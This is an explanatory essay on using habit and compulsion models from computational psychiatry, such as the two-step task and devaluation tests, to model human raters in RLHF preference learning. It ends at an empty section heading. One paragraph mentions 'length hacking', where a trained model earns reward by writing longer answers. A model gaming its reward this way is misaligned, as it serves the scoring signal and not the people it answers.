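# Computational psychiatry models of habit and compulsion as models of human feedback

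## How preference learning models a rater, and what psychologists mean by habit

Preference learning estimates a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, from people's choices, ratings or behaviour. AI developers use it to train systems on judgements that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. The method requires an assumption about how raters, the people who supply the judgements, choose based on what they want. Developers usually assume that a rater picks the better of two options with a probability that rises with the difference in reward. Psychologists and psychiatrists have long studied people whose choices depart from that pattern because of habit, compulsion or addiction, and some have built mathematical models of this behaviour. Those models might describe raters better than the usual assumption does, but few people have tried them on preference learning,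 so the case for them is mostly indirect.

A hypothetical rater compares pairs of chatbot answers and marks the longer one as better in all two hundred comparisons. The rater may value thoroughness, and the longer answers may have been more thorough. Or a trainer may once have told the rater to reward detail, and the rater still applies the rule without believing in it. Or picking the longer answer may have become routine, and the rater no longer reads either one closely. The two hundred labels are the same in all three cases, but a developer would want to learn the preference, check the rule against the current instructions, and discard the habit.

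### From labels to a trained system

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for training a language model on human preferences, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A paid annotator sees a prompt with two responses and indicates the better one. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score, to score preferred responses above rejected ones. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers rarely run this procedure just once in production, and they keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

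A rater's habit can affect more than the responses that rater labelled, for two reasons. The reward model has to generalise from the responses annotators saw to responses nobody has rated, so a regularity in two hundred labels can affect the score of every later answer. The training step can also amplify that effect. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each response's old probability by the exponential of a "tilt" times the reward. If the long answer scores one point above the short one, training multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 2.7 at a tilt of 1 and by about 148 at a tilt of 5.

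Excess length is a known fault of models trained on human preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists verbosity among the biases that pass from preference data into trained models. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute "length hacking", where a model earns reward by writing more, to a biased reward model combined with too weak a penalty on drift. Neither explanation requires raters to favor long answers out of habit, since raters who sincerely like them would produce the same bias.

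### Who supplies the labels

Human raters supply a smaller share of the labels than they once did. When correctness is checkable, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can reward a right answer directly. *RLBFF* (2025) names human feedback and such verifiable rewards as the two main kinds of reinforcement learning applied to language models after their initial training. Developers also use other AI models in place of human raters. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course, Lambert says AI feedback has become the default because a human preference label costs from $1 to over $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

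AI companies still use human comparisons. Lambert reports in the same lecture that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. OpenAI is less specific, saying that GPT-5.6's training data includes information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF but notes that they disclose little. Lambert writes in his textbook that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

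The work is also changing. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports on recruiters who hire professionals to teach and grade models. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes people who spend several hours per task writing a model answer and then detailed criteria for judging other answers. Mercor, a company that organises such work, says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. A lawyer who spends an afternoon drafting a grading standard seems less likely to act from habit than an annotator making their two-hundredth comparison. Habit models therefore probably matter most for fast, repetitive labels and for the clicks of ordinary users, which developers can also collect as feedback.

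### The Boltzmann rule and what it leaves undetermined

The usual model of a rater fits on one line. If rA and rB are the rewards of responses A and B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (rA − rB)))

Beta, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow reward differences. At beta = 0 the rater picks at random, and as beta grows the rater almost always picks the better response. With more than two options, the rater chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of beta times its reward. Such a rater is Boltzmann-rational, and the two-option case with beta set to 1 is the Bradley–Terry model. (Papers on RLHF often use the same letter for the strength of the penalty on drift, or for the tilt. Here it always means the rater's consistency.)

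Psychologically, the rule can describe a rater who perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the formula above. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a more practical reason for the rule's popularity: its closed form makes it easy to fit.

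A rater with beta 1 who faces a reward difference of 1 picks the better response with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A rater with beta 2 who faces a difference of 0.5 also picks it 73% of the time, because the formula depends only on the product of beta and the reward difference. The first rater cares more about the difference but chooses less carefully than the second, and we can't tell them apart from their labels, however many we collect.

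A quantity is identifiable if no two different values of it predict exactly the same observations. The product of beta and the reward difference is identifiable, but neither factor is identifiable separately. The rewards themselves are identifiable only up to a constant, since adding 10 to both rA and rB does not change their difference. When every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, this constant can differ for each prompt, so the labels cannot establish that the answers to one question were better overall than the answers to another.

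Developers set the scale arbitrarily. Leaving beta out of the formula amounts to setting it to 1, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal practice as using one fixed value for all annotators and all comparisons, though its own method adjusts beta for each label. Fixing beta is harmless for a single rater, because it only sets the units of reward, but with several raters it assumes that they all have the same beta. If two raters share a reward function and one chooses with twice the log-odds of the other on every pair, the ratio of their betas is identifiable as 2, and using a common beta ignores that difference. If the raters do not share a reward function, the ratio is again unidentifiable.

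To measure beta itself, a researcher needs comparisons in which the reward is already known. Kaufmann and colleagues describe experiments in which estimating beta from such calibration data improved reward learning, but they judge the approach infeasible for most tasks. Developers ask raters because they don't already know the reward.

Agreement between raters doesn't measure how consistently each rater chooses. In the project behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained language model, annotators agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, even after a screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. If all raters followed the same rule with the same reward gap on every pair, that agreement rate would imply that each picks the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a product of inverse temperature and reward gap of about 1.65. But raters who are perfectly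 consistent and want different things could also agree 73% of the time.

### Why a habit does not look like noise

A low beta does not adequately describe a rater who acts from habit, because the formula gives the better response at least a 50% chance for any beta of zero or more. Lowering beta makes choices more random, but it never makes the rater favour the worse response. A rater who habitually picks the longer answer will favour the worse response whenever it is longer.

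A model is misspecified when its form differs from the process that produced the data. This problem is separate from the ambiguity of scale. When a quantity is not identifiable, several answers fit equally well, and the developer can at least know that. With a misspecified model, the estimate may converge on a single wrong answer and appear more certain as labels accumulate.

The invented rater chose the longer response 200 times out of 200. Under the Boltzmann rule, such consistency implies a very large product of beta and reward difference. Strictly, a model in which only length matters has no finite best fit here, because increasing the reward for length always improves its predictions of the labels. The estimate stops growing only if some outside limit is added. Habit has made the rater more consistent than a careful judge would be, and the fitted model represents that consistency as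 a stronger preference.

A common fix does not help much either. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a variant in which the rater follows the formula 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. This caps the probability of any choice at 95%, which sensibly protects against slips of attention and limits how much a single label can count. But the variant assumes that slips are equally likely to favor either option, so it does not account for a habit that consistently favors one.

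Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that most rater models are static and don't allow for a person who learns, tires or adapts over a session. They concede that developers keep such models because richer ones make learning from feedback harder. A more realistic model with several extra unknowns can do worse than a crude one if the labels don't provide enough information to estimate them.

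### What makes an action a habit

Psychologists who study learning call an action habitual if it continues after its outcome has lost its value. They check this with a devaluation test, in which they make the outcome worthless and see whether the action that earned it continues. This criterion is narrower than the everyday meaning of habit, which covers anything a person does regularly and so would include the rater's two hundred choices by definition.

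*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) summarises a classic study of habit in rats by Adams. Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, some moderately and others extensively. Adams then paired the food with illness while the lever was absent, so no rat ever experienced a lever press followed by anything bad. When the lever was returned, the moderately trained rats left it alone, but the extensively trained rats kept pressing it.

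The experimenter had to devalue the outcome to find out which rats were pressing the lever out of habit, because the pressing alone did not show it. A comparable test for the invented rater would be to announce that the developer now wants short answers, then see whether the rater still chooses long ones. The analogy is imperfect because the announcement changes the rater's instructions as well as the value of the outcome. Ordinary preference data are collected without such a test.

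Later experiments have complicated the link between training and habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* found that rats that worked for alcohol still cut back after devaluation, even after at least 100 sessions, though individual animals varied. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* tested a small group of 13 rats, with the lever's appearance marking the start of each trial. These rats were sensitive to devaluation in the first session but rapidly became insensitive. Counting repetitions is therefore a poor way to diagnose a habit. Whether a rater forms one within two hundred labels might depend on how the task is presented.

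Habit is also specific to particular actions. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice that had trained for a long time kept pressing a lever after the reward was devalued, but their licking and their checking for food still depended on the reward's value. If people are similar, an annotator could judge length out of habit and still be careful about factual errors in the same comparison, so a single "habitual rater" flag would misdescribe that annotator.

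### Stored values and planning

The standard explanation of Adams's result distinguishes two ways of choosing. Under model-based control, an animal or person uses a model of the situation to predict an action's consequences. An animal that has learned that pressing brings food, and that the food causes illness, therefore doesn't press. Under model-free control, the animal or person chooses using stored action values learned from past reward, without predicting consequences.

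Stored values change by the delta rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the reward received minus the expected reward, which is the old value. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, food is worth 1, and the value of pressing starts at 0. The first rewarded press has a prediction error of 1 and raises the value to 0.1. The second has an error of 0.9 and raises it to 0.19. After 50 presses, the value is about 0.995 and the errors are close to zero.

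The food is then devalued. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates a task of this kind, in which poison changes the food's value from 1 to −1. A planner that uses its model of the situation calculates that pressing is now worth −1 and stops. The stored value of pressing is still 0.995, because the rule updates a value only when the action occurs, and no press has yet led to the bad food. Model-free control therefore keeps pressing, and learns about the change only through those presses. If the presses in the test earn nothing, each one produces a negative prediction error, and the stored value falls to about 0.35 after ten of them.

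Stored values alone don't explain why the moderately trained rats stopped, since they too had learned a positive value for the lever. Gershman and colleagues present the usual proposal, that model-based control dominates early, while the stored values are still poor estimates, and model-free control takes over as they become accurate. Planning also takes more computation. People under a memory load choose in a more model-free way, and annotators who work fast may do the same. But the devaluation test defines habit by behaviour and doesn't identify the mechanism. A person might equally repeat an action because they took it before, with no stored value involved.

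Gershman and colleagues stress that a habit saves effort and tends towards the best available action as long as the environment doesn't change. A rater who learned to pick long answers when short ones were mostly evasive was choosing well. The habit becomes a problem when the models improve and the rater still picks long answers.

Observers tend to miss habit in other people. In one of Gershman and colleagues' experiments, 264 adults watched a figure on a map take the same route either two or eight times, then predicted what it would do when a shortcut opened. After two repetitions, 94% expected it to take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% still did. In earlier research on virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people explain behaviour first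 by plans and goals, and only reluctantly by habit. The Boltzmann rule has the same bias towards explaining behaviour by goals.

### Why computational psychiatry offers candidates

Computational psychiatry is the study of mental disorders using mathematical models of learning and choice. In a typical study, people do a repetitive decision task, and researchers fit a model to each person's sequence of choices. The model's parameters describe traits such as how fast the person learns, how much they rely on planning rather than stored values, and how strongly they tend to repeat their last choice. Researchers then test whether these parameters correlate with symptoms such as compulsive checking or drug use. Applying the models to annotators does not imply that they are ill, because everyone has habits and the same equations describe mild and severe cases with different parameter values.

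These models suit preference learning because each assigns a probability to every choice, which is all a developer needs to fit rewards to labels. Most end with a Boltzmann rule, with stored values or a repetition term inside the exponential where preference learning has only reward. Lindner and El-Assady complained that neuroscience was too detailed to be useful yet for modelling human feedback, and that psychology was often too broad. Models that predict one choice at a time fall somewhere between the two in level of detail.

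In a laboratory task, the experimenter pays out the rewards and so can use them to work out how a participant learns and chooses. In preference learning, a developer has to infer the person's reward function together with the planner, which is the rule, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. An impossibility theorem shows that behaviour alone is not enough to recover both without further assumptions. A model that is identifiable from laboratory data may therefore not be identifiable from preference labels.

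A developer who suspects that habit influenced the labels therefore has three options. They can replace the Boltzmann rule with a model of habitual or compulsive choice. They can extend the rule by keeping the reward difference and adding a term for other influences on the choice, such as the rater's previous answer or the length of the response. Or they can keep the rule and put the effort into getting better data. The right option depends on how well the habit models describe human choice and whether preference data contain enough information to fit them.

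## The two-step task: planned choices and cached values

An experimenter can run Adams's devaluation test only once per rat, and it shows only whether the rat kept pressing or stopped. Fitting a model to one person's choices requires many such tests in a row. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used a gambling game, now called the two-step task, in which the value of each outcome drifts from trial to trial. Each drift works like a small devaluation or increase in value, and the player's next choice gives some evidence of whether they took it into account.

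The task has become the usual way to measure how much a person plans. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, describe it as widely considered a gold standard. The model that Daw's team fitted is also still in use. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a trimmed version as a baseline.

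### How the task works

Seventeen healthy adults each played 201 trials. In each trial, the player first chose between two options marked with Tibetan characters, called left and right here although the experimenters shuffled their positions on the screen. Left led to one second screen, say a blue one, 70% of the time and to an orange one 30% of the time. Right had the opposite odds. On the second screen, the player chose between two more options, and that choice paid either money or nothing.

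The 70/30 odds never changed, and the experimenters told the players so. They also told them that each option led mostly to one screen, but not which one. Each of the four second-screen options had its own probability of paying out, and after every trial the computer changed each probability by a small random amount (standard deviation 0.025), keeping it between 25% and 75%. A good option could be mediocre fifty trials later, so the players had to keep learning.

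Suppose a player picks left, lands on the orange screen, which rarely follows left, and wins after choosing an option there. Under model-based control, the player switches to right, because orange now looks more promising and right usually leads there. Under model-free control, the player has only learned that money followed left, so they stay with left. The two kinds of control differ only after rare transitions like this one. After a win that follows a common transition, both favor left, because it preceded the money and is also the best way back to it.

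Researchers can check for both patterns without fitting a learning model, by counting how often a player repeats the previous first choice. In a purely model-free player, a reward makes repetition more likely whether the transition before it was common or rare. In a pure planner, a reward makes repetition more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. Daw and colleagues found both effects in the group as a whole. Of the 17 players, 14 showed a clearly positive effect of reward, 10 showed a clearly positive planning effect, and 7 showed both. The players also tended to repeat their previous first choice regardless of reward or transition, which neither kind of control explains.

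### The hybrid model and one worked trial

Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that includes all three influences. Each first option gets a planned value, Q_MB, and a stored or "cached" value, Q_MF. The model mixes them:

Q = w × Q_MB + (1 − w) × Q_MF

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for someone who relies entirely on cached values. The option that the player chose last time gets a bonus, p, for perseveration. The totals, including the bonus, replace reward in the Boltzmann rule, known in this literature as a softmax.

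The planned value of left is 0.7 times the value of the best option on the blue screen plus 0.3 times the value of the best option on the orange screen. The player recalculates it at every choice. The cached value of left changes only after the player has chosen left. It first moves towards the value of the second-screen option the player then chose, and moves again after the payout by a fraction λ, called the eligibility trace, of the prediction error. At λ = 1 the payout has its full effect on the first choice, and at λ = 0 it has no direct effect.

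This example uses the trial above, with every value starting at 0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 and λ = 1. The player picks left, lands on orange and wins 1. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the value of the chosen orange option rises to 0.75. The planned value of left becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and the planned value of right becomes 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675. The cached value of left rises by half the prediction error, to 0.75, and the cached value of right stays at 0.5.

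| First option | Planned value | Cached value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.575 | 0.75 |
| Right | 0.675 | 0.50 |

The planned value is 0.10 higher for right, and the cached value is 0.25 higher for left. If planning has weight w, left's overall advantage is 0.25 × (1 − w) − 0.10 × w, or 0.25 − 0.35w, which is negative only when w exceeds about 0.71. A player who gives planning 60% of the weight will therefore still lean towards repeating left. With no repetition bonus and beta at 5.19, the median in Daw and colleagues' sample, a pure planner repeats left 37% of the time after this trial and a purely model-free player does so 79% of the time.

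The threshold depends on the other parameters. At λ = 0.57, the median in the sample, it drops to about 0.59 because the payout has less effect on the cached value. If λ is 1 and the player has the sample's median repetition bonus of 0.11, even a pure planner is still slightly more likely to choose left. A single choice is therefore weak evidence about w, and researchers have to estimate all the parameters together from the whole sequence of choices.

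The median w in the original experiment was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59. The hybrid fitted better overall than planning alone or cached values alone, but the researchers estimated that it was the best description of about 48% of the population and that the pure cached-value model best described another 18%. The Boltzmann-rational rater usually assumed in preference learning is roughly the case where w = 1 and p = 0.

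### Whether the cached part is real

A w of 0.39 seems to mean that cached values get most of the weight in these choices. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that such a value mostly reflects players' misunderstanding of the game. When they gave people more detailed instructions, they found little or no simple model-free influence on choices.

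An earlier poster on this work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), reports an experiment in which 45 people played one of two versions of the task. Both versions kept the original odds and payoffs but added a story, about magic carpets or spaceships, that gave a reason for the rare transitions. The median w was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships, compared with 0.27 in an earlier sample of 206 people who had played with abstract instructions. In a later blog post with the same title, the researchers recall that they rewrote the instructions because players in a previous experiment had seemed confused, and that they did not expect the evidence of model-free learning to disappear.

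They also simulated players who only planned but misunderstood the game. Some believed that one of the first options was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Others learned quickly after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly after rare ones (0.2). When the researchers fitted the hybrid model to these simulated choices, both groups appeared to use a mixture of planning and cached values.

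The worked trial shows how this can happen. With a learning rate of 0.8, a reward after a common transition raises left's planned lead to 0.16. With a learning rate of 0.2, a reward after a rare transition gives right a lead of only 0.04. The first effect is larger, so on average reward makes this player more likely to stay. That is the usual sign of model-free control, even though the player has no cached values for the first options.

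The spaceship version was a more direct test because it had several first screens that looked different but meant the same thing. A cached value belongs to a particular option, so a reward should mainly affect later choices on the screen where the player earned it. But the effect of reward was similar across screens with the same meaning, which fits a mistaken plan better than a cached value.

This is strong evidence that w can mislead, but weaker evidence that people hardly use cached values. When other researchers repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 people and the same instructions, they again found a mixture, even after excluding everyone who had failed a comprehension question. Screen layout may matter too. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which keeping the options in fixed positions pushed people towards model-free control, perhaps because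 a particular hand movement can then become routine. Brain scans are also inconclusive. *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies* (Ding, 2025) reports both kinds of learning signal in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward, in a large sample of people doing the task. But Daw and colleagues had already found that the striatal signal most associated with model-free learning also contained planned values, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two separate systems.

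Even if the pattern does not come from misunderstanding the game, cached values may not cause it. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that people store whole sequences of actions, such as the steps in tying a shoelace. In their version of the task, 15 people used the same two keys for both choices over 270 trials. A player who pressed the first key and then the second, and won, might repeat the pair as a unit on the next trial. This makes a rewarded first choice more likely to recur after either kind of transition, as a cached value would.

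The two explanations predict different things about the second press. If players are running a stored sequence, they should repeat the second press even when the trial leads to a different screen from last time. Dezfouli and Balleine looked at those trials and found that players who had just won and repeated their first press also tended to repeat the second. The ordinary hybrid model did not reproduce this.

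Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, noticed that the sequence explanation depends on the payouts being all or nothing. A player can then think of a sequence as leading to "the money screen", without remembering which screen came in between. They instead used payouts from −5 to 5, which make it more natural to remember each second option and its current worth. Someone who plans with sequences should then switch after a reward that followed a rare transition, as any planner would. In two experiments, people showed signs of both stored sequences and model-free control over single actions. So the sequences exist, but they don't seem to explain everything that researchers had attributed to cached values.

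### Whether w measures habit

Two studies did not find that practice at the two-step task made people more model-free, although one might expect it to, since repetition helped to turn a lever press into a habit in Adams's rats. Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, had 20 people play 1,005 trials over five weekly sessions, hoping that practice would strengthen planning and weaken model-free control. Neither changed detectably, but the study was small. Even if each person's scores were fairly stable, it could reliably detect only changes of about 35% or more in the model-free weight and 55% or more in the planning weight. An earlier study by Economides and colleagues, with 768 trials over three days, found more planning after practice, but only when the players had a second task to do at the same time.

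The design of the task may explain this. Daw and colleagues let the payouts drift partly to keep the balance between the two kinds of control steady, and they saw no trend towards habit within their own sessions. The result therefore suggests that a low w reflects how someone approaches a changing problem rather than how ingrained their responses have become, but it doesn't show that people are immune to habit. *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* (Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues, 2016) connects weaker planning with compulsive symptoms. It also cites an experiment in which planning in this task predicted how likely people were to form habits, but the model-free score did not. It seems safer to read a low w as a lack of planning than as a sign of habit.

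People also adjust w to their circumstances, which researchers call arbitration. Held and colleagues tested 140 students on a variant with two starting screens, each showing its own pair of spaceships. Each ship always flew to the same planet, and both pairs served the same two planets. A planner who found treasure on the red planet could use that knowledge from either starting screen, while a model-free player had to learn each pair separately. For 125 trials, the starting screen changed 80% of the time for one group and repeated 80% of the time for the other. Over the next 125 trials, when both groups saw an even mix, mean w was 0.79 in the group that had seen mostly changes and 0.67 in the group that had seen mostly repeats, a modest difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. A simpler regression on the same choices did not show a difference between the groups, so the finding depends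 on the fitted model.

Planning also brings little extra reward in the original game. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that later researchers designed a new version for this reason, and Grosskurth and colleagues say that even a player who chose at random would earn about as much as one who planned. A low w can therefore be a sensible way to save effort, and the same may be true for an annotator paid by the label.

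### How reliably researchers can estimate w

Shahar and colleagues analyzed two-step data from 554 people aged 14 to 24, who did the task twice, about a year and a half apart on average. Estimates of planning based on choices alone were unstable, and the fitting procedure often failed to recover a known w from simulated players. Both problems eased considerably when the researchers used more trials and added reaction times. Reaction times help because a planner is usually ready for the expected second screen, and so responds faster after a common transition than after a rare one.

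Grosskurth and colleagues report higher test–retest reliabilities, 0.83 for the planning weight and 0.85 for the model-free weight, but these are for weights averaged over five sessions. The standard conversion gives about 0.5 for a single session, which is too low to infer much about an individual.

How to interpret the results also depends on the task's design. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that a model-free strategy can look like planning in some variants, the reverse of the error that Feher da Silva and Hare describe. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* adds that slight changes to the task can alter the stay-or-switch patterns of both model-free and planning players. Variants are still common. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) uses 80/20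 transitions and payouts that range from losing four points to gaining five. A w from one variant is not directly comparable with a w from another, and there is even less reason to apply a number such as 0.39 to annotators.

### A rubric change as a devaluation test for raters

The equation itself carries over more easily. The following rater model is original to this reference, and nobody appears to have tested it on annotators.

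Suppose a developer gives raters a rubric, a written list of what makes an answer good, and the rubric rewards detail. For some weeks the raters compare answers, and reviewers approve or reject their work. Then the developer announces that length no longer counts. A planning rater works out which answer is better under the current rubric. A caching rater uses values learned from approvals under the old one. The change of rubric plays the part of devaluation. For pairs of answers that differ only in length,

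log-odds of choosing the longer answer = beta × [w × V_now + (1 − w) × V_old]

Here V_now is the value of the extra length under the current rubric, and V_old is the value the rater learned under the old one. The log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of choosing the longer answer divided by the probability of choosing the shorter one. Before the rubric changes, V_now and V_old are equal and w drops out, so w can't be estimated from labels collected under a single rubric, however many there are. After the change, V_now is zero and only the cached term remains.

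Suppose a rater chooses the longer answer 80% of the time before the change and 60% of the time after it. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.41. The remaining share is 0.41 / 1.39, or about 0.29, so w is about 0.71. The match with the threshold in the worked trial is a coincidence. The estimate is imprecise, since 100 comparisons on each side of the change give a rough 95% interval for w of 0.4 to 1.

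The calculation assumes that the rater has fully learned the old rubric and has read the new one, and that beta stays the same. It also assumes that the rater gets no feedback on comparisons after the change, because each approval or rejection would update the cached values. The rater must also have no general tendency to repeat earlier choices, which is the value-free kind of habit. Finally, the rater must have received feedback from which to form cached values. Players in the two-step task see a payout after every trial, but an annotator may get feedback on only a small sample of their labels, or none.

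The argument also assumes, most importantly, that the rater doesn't care about length apart from the rubric. A second rater might cache nothing and follow the current rubric, but also like longer answers. Suppose the rubric adds 0.98 to this rater's log-odds of choosing the longer answer, and personal taste adds 0.41. Before the change, the total is 1.39 and the rater chooses the longer answer 80% of the time. After the change, only taste remains and the rate falls to 60%. Both rates are the same as the first rater's, and collecting a million labels wouldn't change that.

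A group average is even more ambiguous. If a third of the raters missed the announcement and kept choosing the longer answer 80% of the time, while the rest followed it and split evenly between long and short answers, the group would also choose the longer answer 60% of the time. A developer would need to track each rater separately to rule this out.

A developer could separate raters' own taste from cached values by assigning the starting rubric at random. Half the raters would begin with a rubric that rewards length, and half with one that rewards brevity to the same degree. The developer would then tell both groups that length doesn't count.

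| Percentage choosing the longer answer, before → after | Caching rater (w = 0.71) | Rater who likes length |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric rewarded length | 80% → 60% | 80% → 60% |
| Old rubric rewarded brevity | 20% → 40% | 36% → 60% |

The caching rater leans towards whatever the old rubric rewarded, while the other rater ends up at 60% from either starting point. Ordinary preference data don't allow this comparison when every rater has worked under the same sequence of rubrics.

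The experiment would not settle the question that Feher da Silva and Hare raised, because a rater who plans carefully but believes that the old rule still counts for a little would produce the same numbers in both rows as the caching rater. The remedies differ, since clearer instructions should help a confused rater but may do little for a caching one. A comprehension check after the announcement would catch some of the confusion. Response times might also help, as they do in the two-step task, if a rater who relies on cached values answers faster than one who consults the rubric.

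Some indirect evidence suggests that planning in choices extends to ratings. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* found that people who planned more when choosing also relied more on planned values in their subjective ratings (a correlation of 0.31) and less on mere association with reward (a correlation of −0.39). Those ratings came from a laboratory game, which is very different from judging chatbot answers. If the link holds for annotators, the experiments on instructions and arbitration suggest two simple things to try when a rubric changes: explaining the reason for the new rule, and mixing the kinds of comparison so that raters have to keep consulting the rule.

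## Compulsive symptoms and weaker planning in large online samples

People vary widely in how much they plan in the two-step task, and Gillan and colleagues asked whether those who plan least are also the most compulsive. Compulsivity, which is central to obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), is a loss of control over repetitive, self-harming behaviour, such as washing one's hands for hours or bingeing on food. In *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Fineberg, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues (2017) estimate that about 3% of people have OCD and that milder compulsive behaviour may affect as many as 20%. A large pool of annotators will therefore probably include many people with some compulsive symptoms.

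### Two samples of crowdworkers

Gillan and colleagues recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, so their participants are more like annotators than hospital patients are. Each earned $2 or $2.50 plus a bonus of about 54 cents. In the first experiment, 548 people did the two-step task, a short intelligence test, and questionnaires on OCD symptoms, depression and anxiety. In the second, 1,413 new people did the same and also answered questionnaires on eating disorders, alcohol addiction, impulsivity, apathy, social anxiety and schizotypy (unusual beliefs and experiences). The researchers treated symptoms as a matter of degree and did not diagnose anyone.

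They measured planning with a regression that predicts whether a player repeats the previous first choice:

log-odds of staying = b0 + b1 × reward + b2 × transition + b3 × reward × transition

Reward is +1 after a win and −1 otherwise, and transition is +1 if it was common and −1 if it was rare. Their product is +1 when a planner should stay and −1 when a planner should switch, so its coefficient, b3, measures planning. The coefficient on reward, b1, measures model-free control. The researchers let all four coefficients vary with a person's symptoms, age, gender and IQ, and measured how much b3 changed when the symptom score rose by one standard deviation.

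In the first experiment, b3 was 14% lower for each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms. The evidence was weak (p = 0.049), but the second experiment found the same relationship in a new sample. It also found weaker planning in people with more symptoms of eating disorders, impulsivity or alcohol addiction. Depression, anxiety, apathy and social anxiety had no detectable relationship with planning, and the result for schizotypy depended on the analysis.

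### Why one dimension predicted better than nine questionnaires

The nine questionnaires overlap heavily. Depression and anxiety scores, for example, correlated at 0.81, so a regression that included every total score would have been hard to interpret. Gillan and colleagues instead ran a factor analysis on all 209 questionnaire items to find groups of answers that rise and fall together. Without using the task data, they settled on three dimensions: anxious-depression, compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought, and social withdrawal.

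The compulsive dimension drew on nearly all the items about OCD, eating disorders and alcohol. Each standard deviation increase on this dimension was associated with a 17% lower b3, compared with roughly 14% for the eating disorder questionnaire, the strongest single predictor among the questionnaires. Neither of the other dimensions was associated with weaker planning.

A total score does worse because it adds up answers that have different causes. Someone who binges but never checks locks gets a low OCD score despite being compulsive. The impulsivity questionnaire has the opposite problem, because it includes statements such as "I do not like puzzles". Those items predicted b3, probably because people who dislike puzzles put less effort into the task. A dimension built from many questionnaires captures various forms of compulsive behaviour and reduces the influence of such items. Separating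 compulsion from general distress also helps. Putting all three dimensions into one regression increased the estimated effect of compulsivity by about a quarter.

Factor analysis involves many choices, and a different rule for picking the number of dimensions would have given eight. Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, tested how much those choices matter. They generated 7,665 alternative dimensions by varying the questionnaires and the number of factors, then compared how well each predicted planning in five datasets with 4,990 people in total. The original compulsive dimension ranked ninth, and the top-ranked dimension predicted planning only slightly better. A general dimension of mental ill-health did not predict planning in any of the datasets. These results are good evidence that the compulsive dimension isn't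 an accident of one analysis, but they are weaker as an independent replication because Gillan is also an author and one of the five datasets is the 2016 sample from which the dimension came.

The effect is small. A fall of 17% corresponds to a drop in b3 of 0.046, so the average b3 is about 0.27. For a player who has just won after a common transition and whose other tendencies cancel out, planning raises the chance of staying to about 57% at average compulsivity and to about 56% at one standard deviation above average. Even when Gillan and colleagues selected the individual questionnaire items that best predicted planning, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with people's actual scores, which explains about 1% of the variation between people. The effect sizes in Fox and colleagues are of the same order.

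### Patients, siblings and adolescents

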